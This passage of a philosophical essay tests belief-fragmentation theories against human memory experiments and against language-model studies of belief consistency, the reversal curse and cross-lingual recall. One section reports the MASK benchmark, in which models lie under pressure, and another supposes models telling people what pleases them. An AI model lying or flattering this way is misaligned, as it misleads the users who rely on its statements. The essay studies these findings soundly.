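The same difficulty affects their explanation of implicit bias. Experimenters can weaken someone's automatic association between a social group and a stereotype, but the association often recovers after a short delay. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that a strong association has copies in many fragments, and that the experiment changes only the copy that is active at the time. The association doesn't always recover, though. One paper they cite here, by Devine and colleagues, is titled *Long-Term Reduction in Implicit Race Bias*.

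We could also explain reversion without copies. The experiment may bring counterexamples to mind without changing any stored association, so the effect ends when the person stops thinking about them. To tell the two explanations apart, we could retest some people in the original room and others somewhere new, after the same delay. The bias should stay lower in the original room if fragments are tied to places, but the room should matter much less if people have just stopped thinking about the counterexamples.

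### Corrections that people remember but don't use

Johnson and Seifert's 1994 experiment, which used a story about a warehouse fire, is closer to ordinary belief. They gave people thirteen messages about the fire, one at a time. The fifth message said that there were cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started, and the sixth said that there weren't. After a ten-minute distraction, people answered questions about the fire. Ninety per cent of those who had read the correction still mentioned the paint or gas. One person, when asked why the fire spread so quickly, replied that oil fires are hard to put out.

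More than 90 per cent of participants recalled the correction when asked, and they used it in some of their other answers. But on average, 4.9 of their ten inferences agreed with the discredited message. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that people believed both messages, and that they drew on one fragment to answer questions about causes and another to answer questions about corrections.

This is good evidence against a web of beliefs that updates itself completely, but a single store could produce the same answers. People tend to stay with the first explanation they find, as Mele noted, and the correction offered no other cause for the fire. Some questions also invited speculation, since a participant who was asked for a *possible* cause of toxic fumes could suggest burning paint without believing there was any. Bendaña and Mandelbaum's principles don't clearly predict a boundary between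 fragments here. They think people open new fragments in new environments, but the participants read the fifth and sixth messages one after the other in the same experiment.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum also cite an experiment by Anderson and Kellam in which people thought up a connection between firefighting and attitudes to risk, then saw data that contradicted it. People understood and accepted the data, and relied on them when answering general questions, but they went back to the connection they had thought up when asked about particular cases. We can tell in advance which questions are general and which are particular, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum say that the two kinds produce contradictory answers on many other topics too. But particular questions may cue different memories because they contain different details, as Egan's question about Gretl contained the name.

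Other findings are weaker evidence for fragments. In choice-blindness experiments, people pick the more attractive of two faces, are given the other one, and explain why they chose it, usually without noticing the switch. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think people have both attitudes in such cases, but someone with only a slight preference who trusted the experimenter would also explain the switched choice as their own. Bendaña and Mandelbaum also report that people who read statements they knew to be false judged about half of them true when they saw them again. Familiarity could explain this without a second belief, and people who were guessing would also judge about half of the statements true.

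### Guessing twice

In an experiment by Vul and Pashler, people estimated quantities such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States. They then unexpectedly had to guess again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the benefit was greater after three weeks. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that the guesses drew on different fragments. They argue that if the first guess had used everything a person knew, a second could only have added error.

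This inference doesn't account for how averaging reduces random errors. If a person's guesses are off by b on average, with a standard deviation of σ, the mean squared error of one guess is b² + σ². If the random errors in two guesses have a correlation of r, the mean squared error of the average of the two guesses is b² + σ²(1 + r)/2. When b and σ are both 10, the mean squared error is 200 for a single guess, 180 for the average if r is 0.6, and 160 for the average if r is 0.2.

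A person with one store of information who recalls different parts of it each time would therefore also benefit from guessing twice. Waiting three weeks would help because she would forget her first guess, which would lower r. The experiment shows that people don't use everything they know for each guess, but it doesn't show that what they use comes in blocks.

### What opens a fragment?

Bendaña and Mandelbaum say more than other fragmentationists about when fragments become active. They propose that people open a new fragment in each new environment and store it under a heading, usually their concept of that place. When someone needs information, she first searches the fragment that her surroundings have made active. If that fails, she tries a fragment whose heading matches what she is wondering about, then one whose heading matches something else she has noticed. Next she tries a recently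 active fragment, and finally the largest, meaning the one with the most links between beliefs.

These rules fit the finding that people remember things better in the place where they learned them. They also fit an experiment in which people were more likely to forget an object they were carrying after walking into a different room than after walking the same distance within one room. But the more fallback rules there are, the easier it is to find one that matches what someone did. Both results could also arise because cues from a place affect the recall of each item separately.

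An experiment by Hupbach and colleagues provides stronger evidence because it involved many items at once. People memorised twenty everyday objects from a basket and later learned a second set of objects on a table. Before learning the second set, some of them returned to the first room and recalled the earlier session. When these people later tried to list the first set, they wrongly included many objects from the second, but they didn't add objects from the first set when listing the second. People who had learned the second set in a new room, without a reminder, made fewer mistakes and mixed up the sets equally in both directions.

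Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain that the reminder reopened the first fragment, so people added the second set to it. That accounts for the mistakes in the first list. But if both sets were in the same fragment, objects from the first set should have appeared in the second list too. They didn't, which we can explain by supposing that the second set also had its own fragment.

A single store could produce the same pattern if each memory were linked to the settings in which it had been active. After the reminder, people would link the second set of objects to both sessions, but the first set only to the first session. Thinking of the first session would then bring back both sets, while thinking of the second session would bring back only the second set.

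### One store or two?

These rival explanations again raise the problem that Bendaña and Mandelbaum admit they can't solve, which is how to tell whether a person has two separate stores or one store that they can only partly access.

One test would be to correct a belief in one setting and see whether the correction carries over to another. If it doesn't, the person may have two copies of the belief, only one of which has changed. But she would behave the same way if she had a single copy and stored the correction as a separate memory that came to mind only in the setting where she learned it.

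Neuroscientists can intervene more directly. Hassell, Arellano Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal ensembles regulate circuit-induced relapse of extinguished fear*, altered the neurons active in rats' hippocampus during fear conditioning so that a drug would switch them on again. After extinction, the drug brought the fear back. In another experiment, they marked neurons active after extinction training. Switching these on prevented the relapse that silencing part of the thalamus could otherwise cause. Lacagnina and colleagues (2019) similarly increased fear by stimulating one group of neurons with light and suppressed it by stimulating another.

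This is strong evidence that extinction doesn't simply erase fear. But we should expect two memories to involve different neurons even if they are in the same store. Researchers also disagree about what the second group of neurons does. According to *Prefrontal-hippocampal interactions supporting the extinction of emotional memories*, the prefrontal cortex may block the fear memory directly, and the extinction neurons may be a by-product of the animal noticing that it is now safe. If so, one memory remains and the animal can't retrieve it. *How Fear Memory is Updated* presents evidence that the two groups increasingly overlap, so some fear neurons may become extinction neurons.

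Bendaña's later dissertation, *Fragmentation and Some Applications* (2024), defines a minimal version of the view that avoids the problem. It requires only that access to information be selective and dependent on circumstances, rather than global and constant. The evidence strongly supports this version, but context-dependent retrieval, which looked like a rival, now counts as an instance of it, as would Norby's cue-dependent retrieval. The minimal version also leaves open whether information is accessed in blocks.

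### Which requirements does the evidence meet?

The human evidence meets the requirement that access conditions be fixed in advance, because experimenters choose the room or the type of question before they observe anyone's behavior, and that choice affects the result. For single associations, the evidence also meets the requirement that integration fail at the predicted boundary. What people learn during extinction affects them in that setting but mostly not in the setting where they learned the threat. The warehouse experiment also shows a failure of integration, but it is less clear that anyone could have predicted where it would occur.

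The evidence doesn't yet show the stable boundary that fragmentation requires. Renewal lasts well enough, since Charles and colleagues found it whether extinction began one day or 27 days after the shocks. But most of these experiments follow a single tone, rumour or estimate, so they can't show that one boundary divides many beliefs. Hupbach's experiment comes closest, with twenty objects on each side, but it tested which objects people listed, not what they believed. Bendaña and Mandelbaum themselves say they have not established that fragmentation is true.

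### From rats to Sam

Nearly all of this evidence concerns inconsistency in general. The exception is the prediction that people will resist revising beliefs about themselves more than beliefs about logic. Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that most people would accept that 2 + 2 isn't always 4 in some unusual algebra if experts told them so, but that hardly any evidence would convince them that they were bad or stupid. They use this to explain why people who go through a painful initiation tend to like the group more. The new member unconsciously reasons that only an idiot would suffer so much for a group she didn't like, and that she isn't an idiot, so she must like it. People with low self-esteem, who are less sure that they aren't idiots, don't show the effect.

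According to the thesis of multiple resistance, beliefs about oneself are strong partly because so many fragments contain copies of them. But people also want to be good and clever, and on Mele's account that wish would be enough to bias how they treat the evidence. The two explanations differ over beliefs that someone uses everywhere but doesn't care about. A woman who has lived at one address for twenty years must have many copies of her belief about where she lives. After she moves, she may drive to the old house by mistake, as fragmentation predicts. But she won't argue with anyone who tells her that she has moved, so the number of copies may explain why an old belief lingers but doesn't explain why people defend it.

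The findings make it more plausible that what Sam knows about Sally could affect him in some settings and not in others. Losonsky's example, in which people recognise that someone close to them is anorexic only when they have time to reflect, also seems less strange if emotions can act as contexts. But Bendaña and Mandelbaum's principles would not divide Sam's mind where self-deception requires. He heard about Jones from a friend, and he sees at home that Sally comes back late. If he stores information by place, he should find some evidence against her in both settings. His happy memories of her would mostly be stored with the late nights, since both belong to home.

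Their theory comes closest to Sam's case when it addresses contradictory beliefs that become active together. They think this causes discomfort, which the mind relieves by making the fragments consistent and merging them. It may delete the weaker belief or sequester it, moving it to another fragment and cutting its connections so that it rarely comes to mind. If Sam sequestered the thought that Sally was unfaithful, discomfort would have helped create the boundary between fragments. Aronowitz, who thinks the literature on fragmentation has neglected feeling, gives an example that doesn't fit this proposal well. Augustine described driving physical images of God out of his mind, only for them to return at once. He noticed the conflict and suffered from it, but the two ways of thinking didn't merge.

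Bendaña and Mandelbaum call their proposal about merging speculative, but they cite evidence that after people change an attitude, they have trouble recalling the old one and tend to think they have always held the new one. We would expect the same if the mind had overwritten the old attitude. To show that Sam had sequestered a belief, we would need evidence that it still guided him in some circumstances and that he had put it away because it was painful. Renewal shows that an old fear can survive after it stops affecting behaviour, but a rat stops freezing because the shocks have stopped, regardless of what it wants to be true.

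## Is one belief per question enough to predict what a language model does?

A language model doesn't remember its earlier answers unless they are in the prompt, so researchers can ask it about the same thing many times without one answer affecting the next. This wouldn't work with Sam, who would soon notice that all the questions were about Sally. Language models are therefore good subjects for the held-out test, in which a fragmented account has to predict new behaviour better than a unified one.

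In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) worked out what the unified account predicts. They asked whether one number per case, representing how strongly a model believes something, is enough to predict its answers to many different questions.

### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In Werewolf, a party game in which players with secret roles try to work out who the werewolves are, the model reads a transcript and judges whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third domain, it reads a social science experiment's materials and judges which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

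The model received 16 prompts for each case. In three, it had to estimate how likely the unknown was, either as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In the other 13, it had to make a decision. When the case was about screening a patient, for example, one prompt contained only the question of whether to screen. Four gave a probability above which the model should screen, four included how much worse it was to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one, and four offered a bet that the patient was sick.

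The last twelve prompts were matched. A bet that wins r points if the patient is sick and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when the probability of disease is above 1/(r + 1). For r = 2, that threshold is one third, so a model should accept the bet in exactly the cases where it would screen if told to screen above a 33.3 per cent probability of disease, or if told that missing a sick patient was twice as bad as screening a healthy one. If one fragment guided what a model said about probabilities and another guided how it bet, these prompts could reveal the difference.

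### One number for each case

Smolin and Wilder's formula gives each case a hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that the patient is sick. The probability the model states is z on average, with some scatter. For a yes-or-no decision, the chance of a yes is given by

logit(chance of yes) = α + β × logit(z),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Each decision prompt has its own α and β, which are the same for every case in a domain. β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely.

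If α is 2.2 and β is 2 for the plain question about screening, the model will recommend screening about 10 per cent of the time when z is 0.1, half the time when z is 0.25, and 90 per cent of the time when z is 0.5. It behaves roughly as if it had a threshold of 0.25. A larger β would make the change from no to yes more abrupt.

Without these restrictions, one number could encode any behaviour. We could let 0.3171 stand for one pattern of 16 answers and 0.3172 for a completely different one. Norby's charge of emptiness would then apply to the unified account.

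Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to about 80 per cent of the cases. For each remaining case, they inferred z from the model's three judgements of likelihood and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions. They then did the reverse, predicting the judgements from the decisions.

They measured success by concordance and R². Concordance is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for. The most capable of the nine models had concordances of 0.8 to 0.95 and R² values of 60 to 90 per cent. Less capable models did much worse, broadly in line with their general ability.

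In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted a shared version of the formula to two of the domains and two of the three types of matched decision, then used it to predict decisions of the remaining type in the remaining domain. For the best models, the predictions were still highly accurate. We could use such a model's answers about patients and Werewolf to learn how it decides, then use its other answers about an experiment to predict how it would bet on that experiment.

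The best models' stated probabilities also predicted their decisions well. The stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got by using all the other answers. If Sam were like this, his friends could tell how he would treat Sally by asking him how likely she was to be having an affair.

### Would a second number help?

Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. A single belief could explain this, without a separate belief for betting. A model might rank the patients in the same order throughout but apply a higher threshold to bets, just as Sam might think an affair equally likely everywhere but mind it more at home. Two beliefs would be a better explanation if the order changed, for example if the model gave Ann a higher probability of being sick than Bob but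 bet as if Bob were more likely to be sick.

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model's decisions follow a different belief from the one it states by giving each case a second hidden number. The stated probability still depended only on the first number, but the decisions could depend on both. If the decisions followed a different belief, the second number should have improved the predictions. Across all 27 combinations of model and domain, it did not detectably improve them.

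Smolin and Wilder also checked whether the models' decisions reflected knowledge that their inferred beliefs left out. They used a condition from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin and colleagues, 2026). If a belief accounts for someone's decisions, then once we know the belief, also knowing the decisions shouldn't help us predict the truth. Suppose a model seems equally confident that each of 20 patients is sick, but recommends screening only ten of them, and those ten turn out to be sick far more often. The model would then be using information that the inferred belief doesn't contain. For highly capable models, Smolin and Wilder found very little of this, on average less than 5 per cent relative to how common the outcome was.

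This is good evidence against one kind of fragmentation, in which a model judges the same evidence differently depending on whether it is asked for a probability or a decision. It is much weaker evidence against fragmentation in general. Each prompt contained the evidence the model needed, so the study didn't test whether facts stored in a model's weights are available in some contexts and not in others. Similarly, if Elga and Rayo's eyewitness had a photograph of the culprit in front of her, she would probably describe the same face at the line-up and to the police artist, and we would learn nothing about her memory.

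The success of a single number also doesn't show that a single internal state produces all the answers. Two doctors who have never met will often agree about which patients are most at risk if they read the same charts. One number per patient might predict both doctors' decisions very well, even though the doctors hold two separate beliefs about each patient. Each case in the study had only one unknown, so the results can't show whether several beliefs become available and unavailable together.

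### Beliefs that change during reasoning

Every prompt included an instruction to reason before answering, so the model's belief could depend on the reasoning it wrote. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases from each domain and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece.

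About half of the variance in a model's answers about the same case came from differences in the reasoning it had just written. Smolin and Wilder also generally made better predictions when they inferred the belief from answers that followed the same reasoning. They conclude that it is sometimes useful to attribute a belief to an instance (a model together with a particular text) rather than to the model in general.

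These shifting beliefs are not yet evidence of fragments. Nobody can predict which line of reasoning a model will write, so we have no access condition to put in a table. The models seem more like Vul and Pashler's participants, who gave different estimates when they guessed twice. A model's belief may also change for good reason, if its new reasoning includes a detail from the patient's profile that it missed before.

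### Betting against a stated belief

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much less agreement between what models say and what they do. They tested seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 366 questions about future events. They measured each model's confidence that an event would happen, then gave it the market odds in a separate prompt and asked it to bet. Someone who thinks an event is likelier than the odds imply should bet that it will happen. Each model bet on the side its own confidence favoured at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models bet on the other side more than half the time.

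When Pal and colleagues asked the models to bet on a fair coin, all but one consistently chose the right side of the bet, so the models were not simply bad at betting. Their bets on future events were also consistent. When the researchers changed how the models should value their winnings, the correlation between the sides they chose was about 90 per cent. The models therefore seemed to bet in one consistent way and report their confidence in another, as we would expect if they had one fragment for each.

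The odds in the betting prompt are evidence, but they don't explain why a model would change sides. If it assigns an event a 60 per cent chance, is given odds that imply 45 per cent, and revises its estimate to 52.5 per cent, it should still bet on the event. Random variation could make it change sides when its confidence is close to the odds, but should not by itself make it choose the wrong side most of the time.

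A systematic difference between betting and reporting could make a model's bets contradict its reports, even if the model had only one belief. Suppose it always reports a probability 20 percentage points lower than the one it bets on. It would often bet on the wrong side by Pal and colleagues' measure, although its bets and reports ranked the events in the same order. This would not be evidence against the unified account under Smolin and Wilder's formula, which estimates a separate threshold for each type of decision. The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to.

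Pal and colleagues' other experiments are harder to explain this way, because they compare rankings. In one, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool that always gave the right answer, but were told to use it only if they were unsure. A consistent model would search more often when it was less confident. Most models did so to some extent, but for some models and measures of confidence, searching was almost unrelated to confidence.

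In another experiment, the researchers told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether they changed them. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that a model always sticks more often to answers it is more confident in, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. The scores also depended heavily on how the researchers measured confidence. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.59 when they used how often it repeated an answer, but 0.04 when they used the probability that it would call the answer true.

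Pal and colleagues suggest that their methods may not measure the confidence a model acts on, and that a model may have no fixed confidence to measure. They think both explanations are probably partly true. More accurate models tended to be more consistent, but with many exceptions. The models they tested were older than the best ones Smolin and Wilder tested, and had to rely on what they had learned in training instead of evidence in the prompt. Either difference could explain why they did worse.

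Later work has found similar gaps. According to *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models often state their uncertainty accurately but act as if mistakes carried almost no penalty, even when the penalties are severe. This looks more like a bad decision rule than a second belief, since a gambler who knows the odds can still bet recklessly. But if a model's stated confidence mainly reflects how committed it is to an answer, as *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests, then it may be a poor measure of how likely the model takes the answer to be true.

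### A secret that nobody wrote down

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a version of Twenty Questions. They asked a model to choose one of ten numbers, or one of ten things, and keep it secret while another model asked yes-or-no questions. After each turn, they copied the conversation and used the copy to ask the first model what it had chosen, so this question never appeared in the game itself.

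The models kept changing their reports of what they had chosen. GPT-4o named a different number after 43 per cent of turns, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so after every turn. When they chose things instead of numbers, GPT-4o changed its answer after 23 per cent of turns and Claude after 12 per cent. Nearly every game included at least one change. Randomness in choosing words doesn't explain most of these changes, because the researchers turned it off wherever they could.

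But the models may never have chosen anything. A child who falsely says she has thought of a number can still answer every question so that at least one number fits, and name any of those numbers if someone asks. GPT-4o's results look like this, with yes-or-no answers that never contradicted one another but a reported number that kept changing. When the researchers included the models' choices in the conversation, those choices were stable.

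The experiment therefore shows that a model's report of a secret choice may not describe a choice it had already made. It tells us less about beliefs, because until the model chose a number, there was no fact about the number for it to be right or wrong about. Luo and colleagues measured the "internal belief" by asking the model, not by examining its activations, so their results can't show whether it had made a choice that it failed to report.

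They also trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 14B, to keep giving the same report. This reduced the share of turns on which its report changed from 37 to 14 per cent, but the model's yes-or-no answers still contradicted one another in every game. More stable reports aren't necessarily a better guide to the rest of a model's behaviour.

### When does an answer count as a belief?

One way to deal with unstable answers is not to count them as beliefs. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) do this in *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of whether models lie. They ask a model about a fact three times in neutral terms, for example whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief about the matter. Larger models give consistent answers more often.

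Ren and colleagues also put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to misstate the fact, and count it as lying if it contradicts its belief. GPT-4o lied in 44.5 per cent of cases. The checks make this a fairer test, because a model that gives different answers at random isn't lying. But they also make it unsuitable for finding fragments, because Ren and colleagues would record "no belief" for a model that answered the direct questions one way and the indirect ones another. A fragmentationist would want to know whether the same division appeared for other facts.

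A fragmentationist might also suggest that a model under pressure relies on a different fragment, and so isn't lying. Ren and colleagues have some evidence against this. When they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers agreed with their classification 83.6 per cent of the time. But removing the pressure could also bring back the fragment that guides the model's neutral answers, which it would then use to judge its earlier statement. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need evidence of what the model takes to be true while still under pressure.

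When researchers fine-tune a model for an experiment and then find conflicting beliefs in it, the fine-tuning may have caused the conflict. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that leading models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same question repeatedly, but that models fine-tuned on a narrow task often do.

### Is successful prediction enough for belief?

Whether these results show that language models have beliefs depends partly on what a belief is. Interpretationists, such as Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain sufficiently complex behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that, on this view, the kind of internal states a system has doesn't directly matter. If we can predict what a model will do by supposing that it thinks a patient is probably sick and that it wants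 to follow its instructions, that is evidence that it does think so. Smolin and Wilder don't commit to interpretationism, but their results are evidence of this kind.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat to attributing beliefs to language models is instability, since a small change in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. One of the two replies they suggest is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs. This fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that beliefs depend partly on the preceding reasoning, but it would also make fragmentation between conversations impossible by definition, because a model that contradicted in one conversation what it said in another would count as two agents who disagreed rather than one fragmented agent.

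The other reply is that a model may have stable beliefs and goals but say different things to different people, perhaps to please them. This could be true, but we would need to predict when the model would say what it believed. Otherwise we could explain away any contradiction as a lie, just as a fragmentationist who sets no fixed access conditions could explain it by adding another fragment.

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske raise the main objection to interpretationism. They hold that a belief must be an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. This might matter in the case of the two doctors. If one number predicts everything a model does, an interpretationist has little reason to say the model has more than one belief about each patient, even if separate processes inside it produce its probabilities and its bets.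 A representationalist would want to know whether those processes share a state.

An interpretationist can reply that if the process behind a model's bets and the process behind its stated probabilities always agree, calling them two beliefs explains nothing more. That seems right, but the distinction would matter if a change affected only one of them. If a new fact reached only the process behind the bets, the model's bets and stated probabilities would no longer match, and we could not have predicted this from a theory based only on their past agreement. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that we have less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but much better access to what happens inside them. Researchers can therefore change a fact inside a model and see which of its answers change too.

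## Do language models hold a fact in one context and lack it in another?

Smolin and Wilder's models had all the evidence about a patient in the prompt. Models can also answer from what they learned in training, when the prompt contains only the question. If models have fragments, we should expect to find them in these answers. Researchers can also control the content and form of a model's training data before they test it, so they can specify an access condition in advance, check it against many facts, and see whether what a model learned under one condition is available under another.

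### Tom Cruise's mother

Elga and Rayo's Jack can say which apartment Beatrice Ogden lives in, but can't say who lives in that apartment. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in language models. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities that put the description before the name, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model was then right 96.7 per cent of the time when a question gave the description and asked for the name, but 0.1 per cent of the time when it gave the name and asked for the description. When the training sentences instead put the name first and the question gave the description, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

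Models had similar trouble with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Models could easily reverse a fact when it was stated in the prompt.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) traces the problem to the fact that most language models learn by predicting each word from the words before it. A sentence that begins with Tom Cruise and ends with his mother trains a model to name her when given his name, but not to name him when given hers. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the problem remains even after training on trillions of words, because most facts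 are rare. They reduced it by also training models on text with the word order reversed.

With the reversal curse, we can tell in advance which cue will make a fact available by checking which name came first in the training text. This rule holds across many facts, but it doesn't divide them into groups that become available together. A mention of Tom Cruise makes one fact available, and a mention of "Abyssal Melodies" another. This is what we would expect from cue-dependent retrieval, Norby's rival explanation.

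### Facts that models can recite but not recall

More recent models have less trouble with reversed questions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Of the facts it had evidently learned, GPT-5 could recall 82.9 per cent when the question followed the order of the article and 74 per cent when the question reversed it. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, the gap shrank from about 9 percentage points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any model, and easier for most. Like Egan's Lucille, who agreed that the youngest von Trapp child was Gretl, the models could recognise answers they couldn't produce.

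Calderon and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models make factual errors because they never learned a fact or because they can't retrieve it. To test whether a model had learned a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia passage stating that fact, typically about 100 words, cut off just before the answer. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. If it was right more than half the time on either task, they counted the fact as "encoded". They counted the fact as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage, two in each direction.

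GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent when they answered without reasoning first, and still failed on 11 or 12 per cent when they reasoned. For example, a model might correctly complete a passage about Oasis but be unable to say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

Most of the facts were available in both settings, which counts against there being one fragment for reading an encyclopaedia and another for answering questions. The failures were concentrated among obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6 per cent of the encoded facts from the most-visited pages, but only 63.3 per cent of those from the least-visited. Rewording a question made no detectable difference in any of 104 comparisons. The results fit a single store in which some memories are weak and need strong cues, such as 100 words of the original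 article.

The failures do seem to be failures of retrieval. When reasoning models used their reasoning, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts they had missed, but at most 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded. Each fact took only one step to recall, so the models had little need to infer the answers from other things they knew. But Calderon and colleagues define encoding by what a model can do with the passage, and did not look for the facts inside the models. Their evidence that a model has stored a fact is therefore that it can retrieve the fact with enough help.

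### Facts that stay in one language

Language is a better candidate for a boundary between fragments, because the language of a question could affect whether a model can recall thousands of facts. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, looked for facts that models had probably learned in only one language. They chose Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. For instance, only the German Wikipedia had an article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. They wrote 384 questions from such articles and translated each into the other 11 languages.

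When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best models tested, could answer a question in its original language, they answered the translated version correctly about two thirds of the time. The rate varied by language pair. Gemini 2.0 Pro could answer in Indonesian every question it could answer in German, but it could answer in Japanese only 23.5 per cent of the questions it could answer in Portuguese. Facts carried over more easily between languages that share a script. Larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family held more facts, but the share that carried over rose only slightly above 14 billion parameters.

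Goldman and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help:

| What the prompt contained | Known facts that carried over |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 62.3% |
| A suggestion to use knowledge from other languages | 64.4% |
| The name of the language with the relevant article | 70.0% |
| That language and the article's title | 75.8% |
| The relevant text in its original language | 96.0% |

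The last row shows that the model rarely had trouble reading one language and answering in another. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) found that all five models it tested understood equivalent texts less well in some languages than in others, so a model that fails in Japanese may have misunderstood the question. With Goldman's facts, though, the model mostly had trouble retrieving them.

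The condition was fixed in advance and applied to many facts, but some knowledge carried over between Portuguese and Japanese, which should not have happened if language strictly divided what a model knows. Cue-dependent retrieval could also explain why script matters. A Japanese name looks quite different in Latin letters, so a question in Portuguese may lack the cue needed to retrieve the fact. Naming the source language helped without supplying any such name, which suggests that language itself has some effect, but giving the article's title helped further.

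The division persists in newer models. *INCLUDE-2.0* (November 2026) tested models on regional facts in English and in the region's own language. When the leading models could answer a question in only one of the two, it was the local language 61 to 73 per cent of the time, so always predicting the local language would be right about two times in three. For models with openly available weights, the figure was 36 to 61 per cent, so the same prediction might do no better than chance.

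In these studies, researchers could only estimate what the models were trained on. A fact missing from the Japanese Wikipedia may still appear elsewhere on the Japanese internet. To find out whether a model fails to transfer information from one context to another, researchers have to control its training.

### The same text in eight vocabularies

In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) created separate contexts artificially by encoding text in several versions. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. Howe and Wingate gave each token a different number in each version. They added 16,384, the size of their vocabulary, to get from one version to the next, so token 500 became token 16,884 and then 33,268. The versions had the same grammar and the same kinds of content, like English and English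 in a simple cipher. But a model had to learn a separate embedding, a list of numbers representing the token, for "apple" in each version, and these embeddings started out random.

Howe and Wingate trained models with 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters, dividing the training text equally among up to eight versions. A model that shared nothing between c versions would learn each from only 1/c of the data and could need up to c times as much text to do equally well. A model with 42 million parameters took five times as many steps to reach the same accuracy with eight versions as with one.

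More training did not make up the whole difference. Howe and Wingate measured accuracy by the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives the actual next token. After a million steps, a model with 14.7 million parameters had a loss 0.154 higher with two versions than with one, and 0.310 higher with four. The model therefore typically gave the right token about 14 per cent less probability with two versions (e^−0.154 ≈ 0.86) and 27 per cent less with four (e^−0.310 ≈ 0.73).

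This suggests that the models were using up capacity by learning the same things several times. In another experiment, Howe and Wingate trained models on English together with Russian, a second version of English, or random tokens. Russian and the second version of English both made the model worse at the first version, but random tokens did not, so the extra vocabulary caused the problem only when it contained something to learn.

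A model could have avoided this loss. When Howe and Wingate started each token, such as "apple", with the same embedding in every version, the model learned as efficiently as it did with a single version, even though the embeddings could drift apart during training. They also took a model already trained on one version, copied its embeddings for the others, and trained it a little more. It soon did as well on each version as the original model had on its one version. These experiments, which Howe and Wingate call existence proofs, show that one set of weights can handle all the versions without loss, but ordinary training from a random start doesn't find it.

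### Translation without sharing

Howe and Wingate added pairs of passages that gave the same text in two versions, to test whether a model would unify the versions once it learned how they corresponded. The models soon learned to translate almost perfectly, giving the correct token a probability of more than 96 per cent on passages they hadn't seen. In most cases, though, they were no better at predicting ordinary text.

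The exceptions are odd, because they occurred when there were more versions to unify. With eight versions, translations helped once they made up enough of the data. At about 1 billion parameters, the extra loss stayed between 0.35 and 0.44 when translations made up a quarter of the data or less, but fell to between 0.19 and 0.24 when they made up half or more. With only two versions, adding translations slightly increased the loss. Another method, which directly trained the model to represent the same text similarly in different versions, removed more than 80 per cent of the extra loss with six or eight versions but none with two. Howe and Wingate have no definite explanation, though a model may be able to learn everything twice but not eight times.

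Knowing how two bodies of information correspond is not enough to unite them. Howe and Wingate's models could convert any sentence from one version into the other, but usually did not use what they had learned in one to predict text in the other. Lewis, by contrast, corrected his beliefs about Princeton as soon as his fragments came together.
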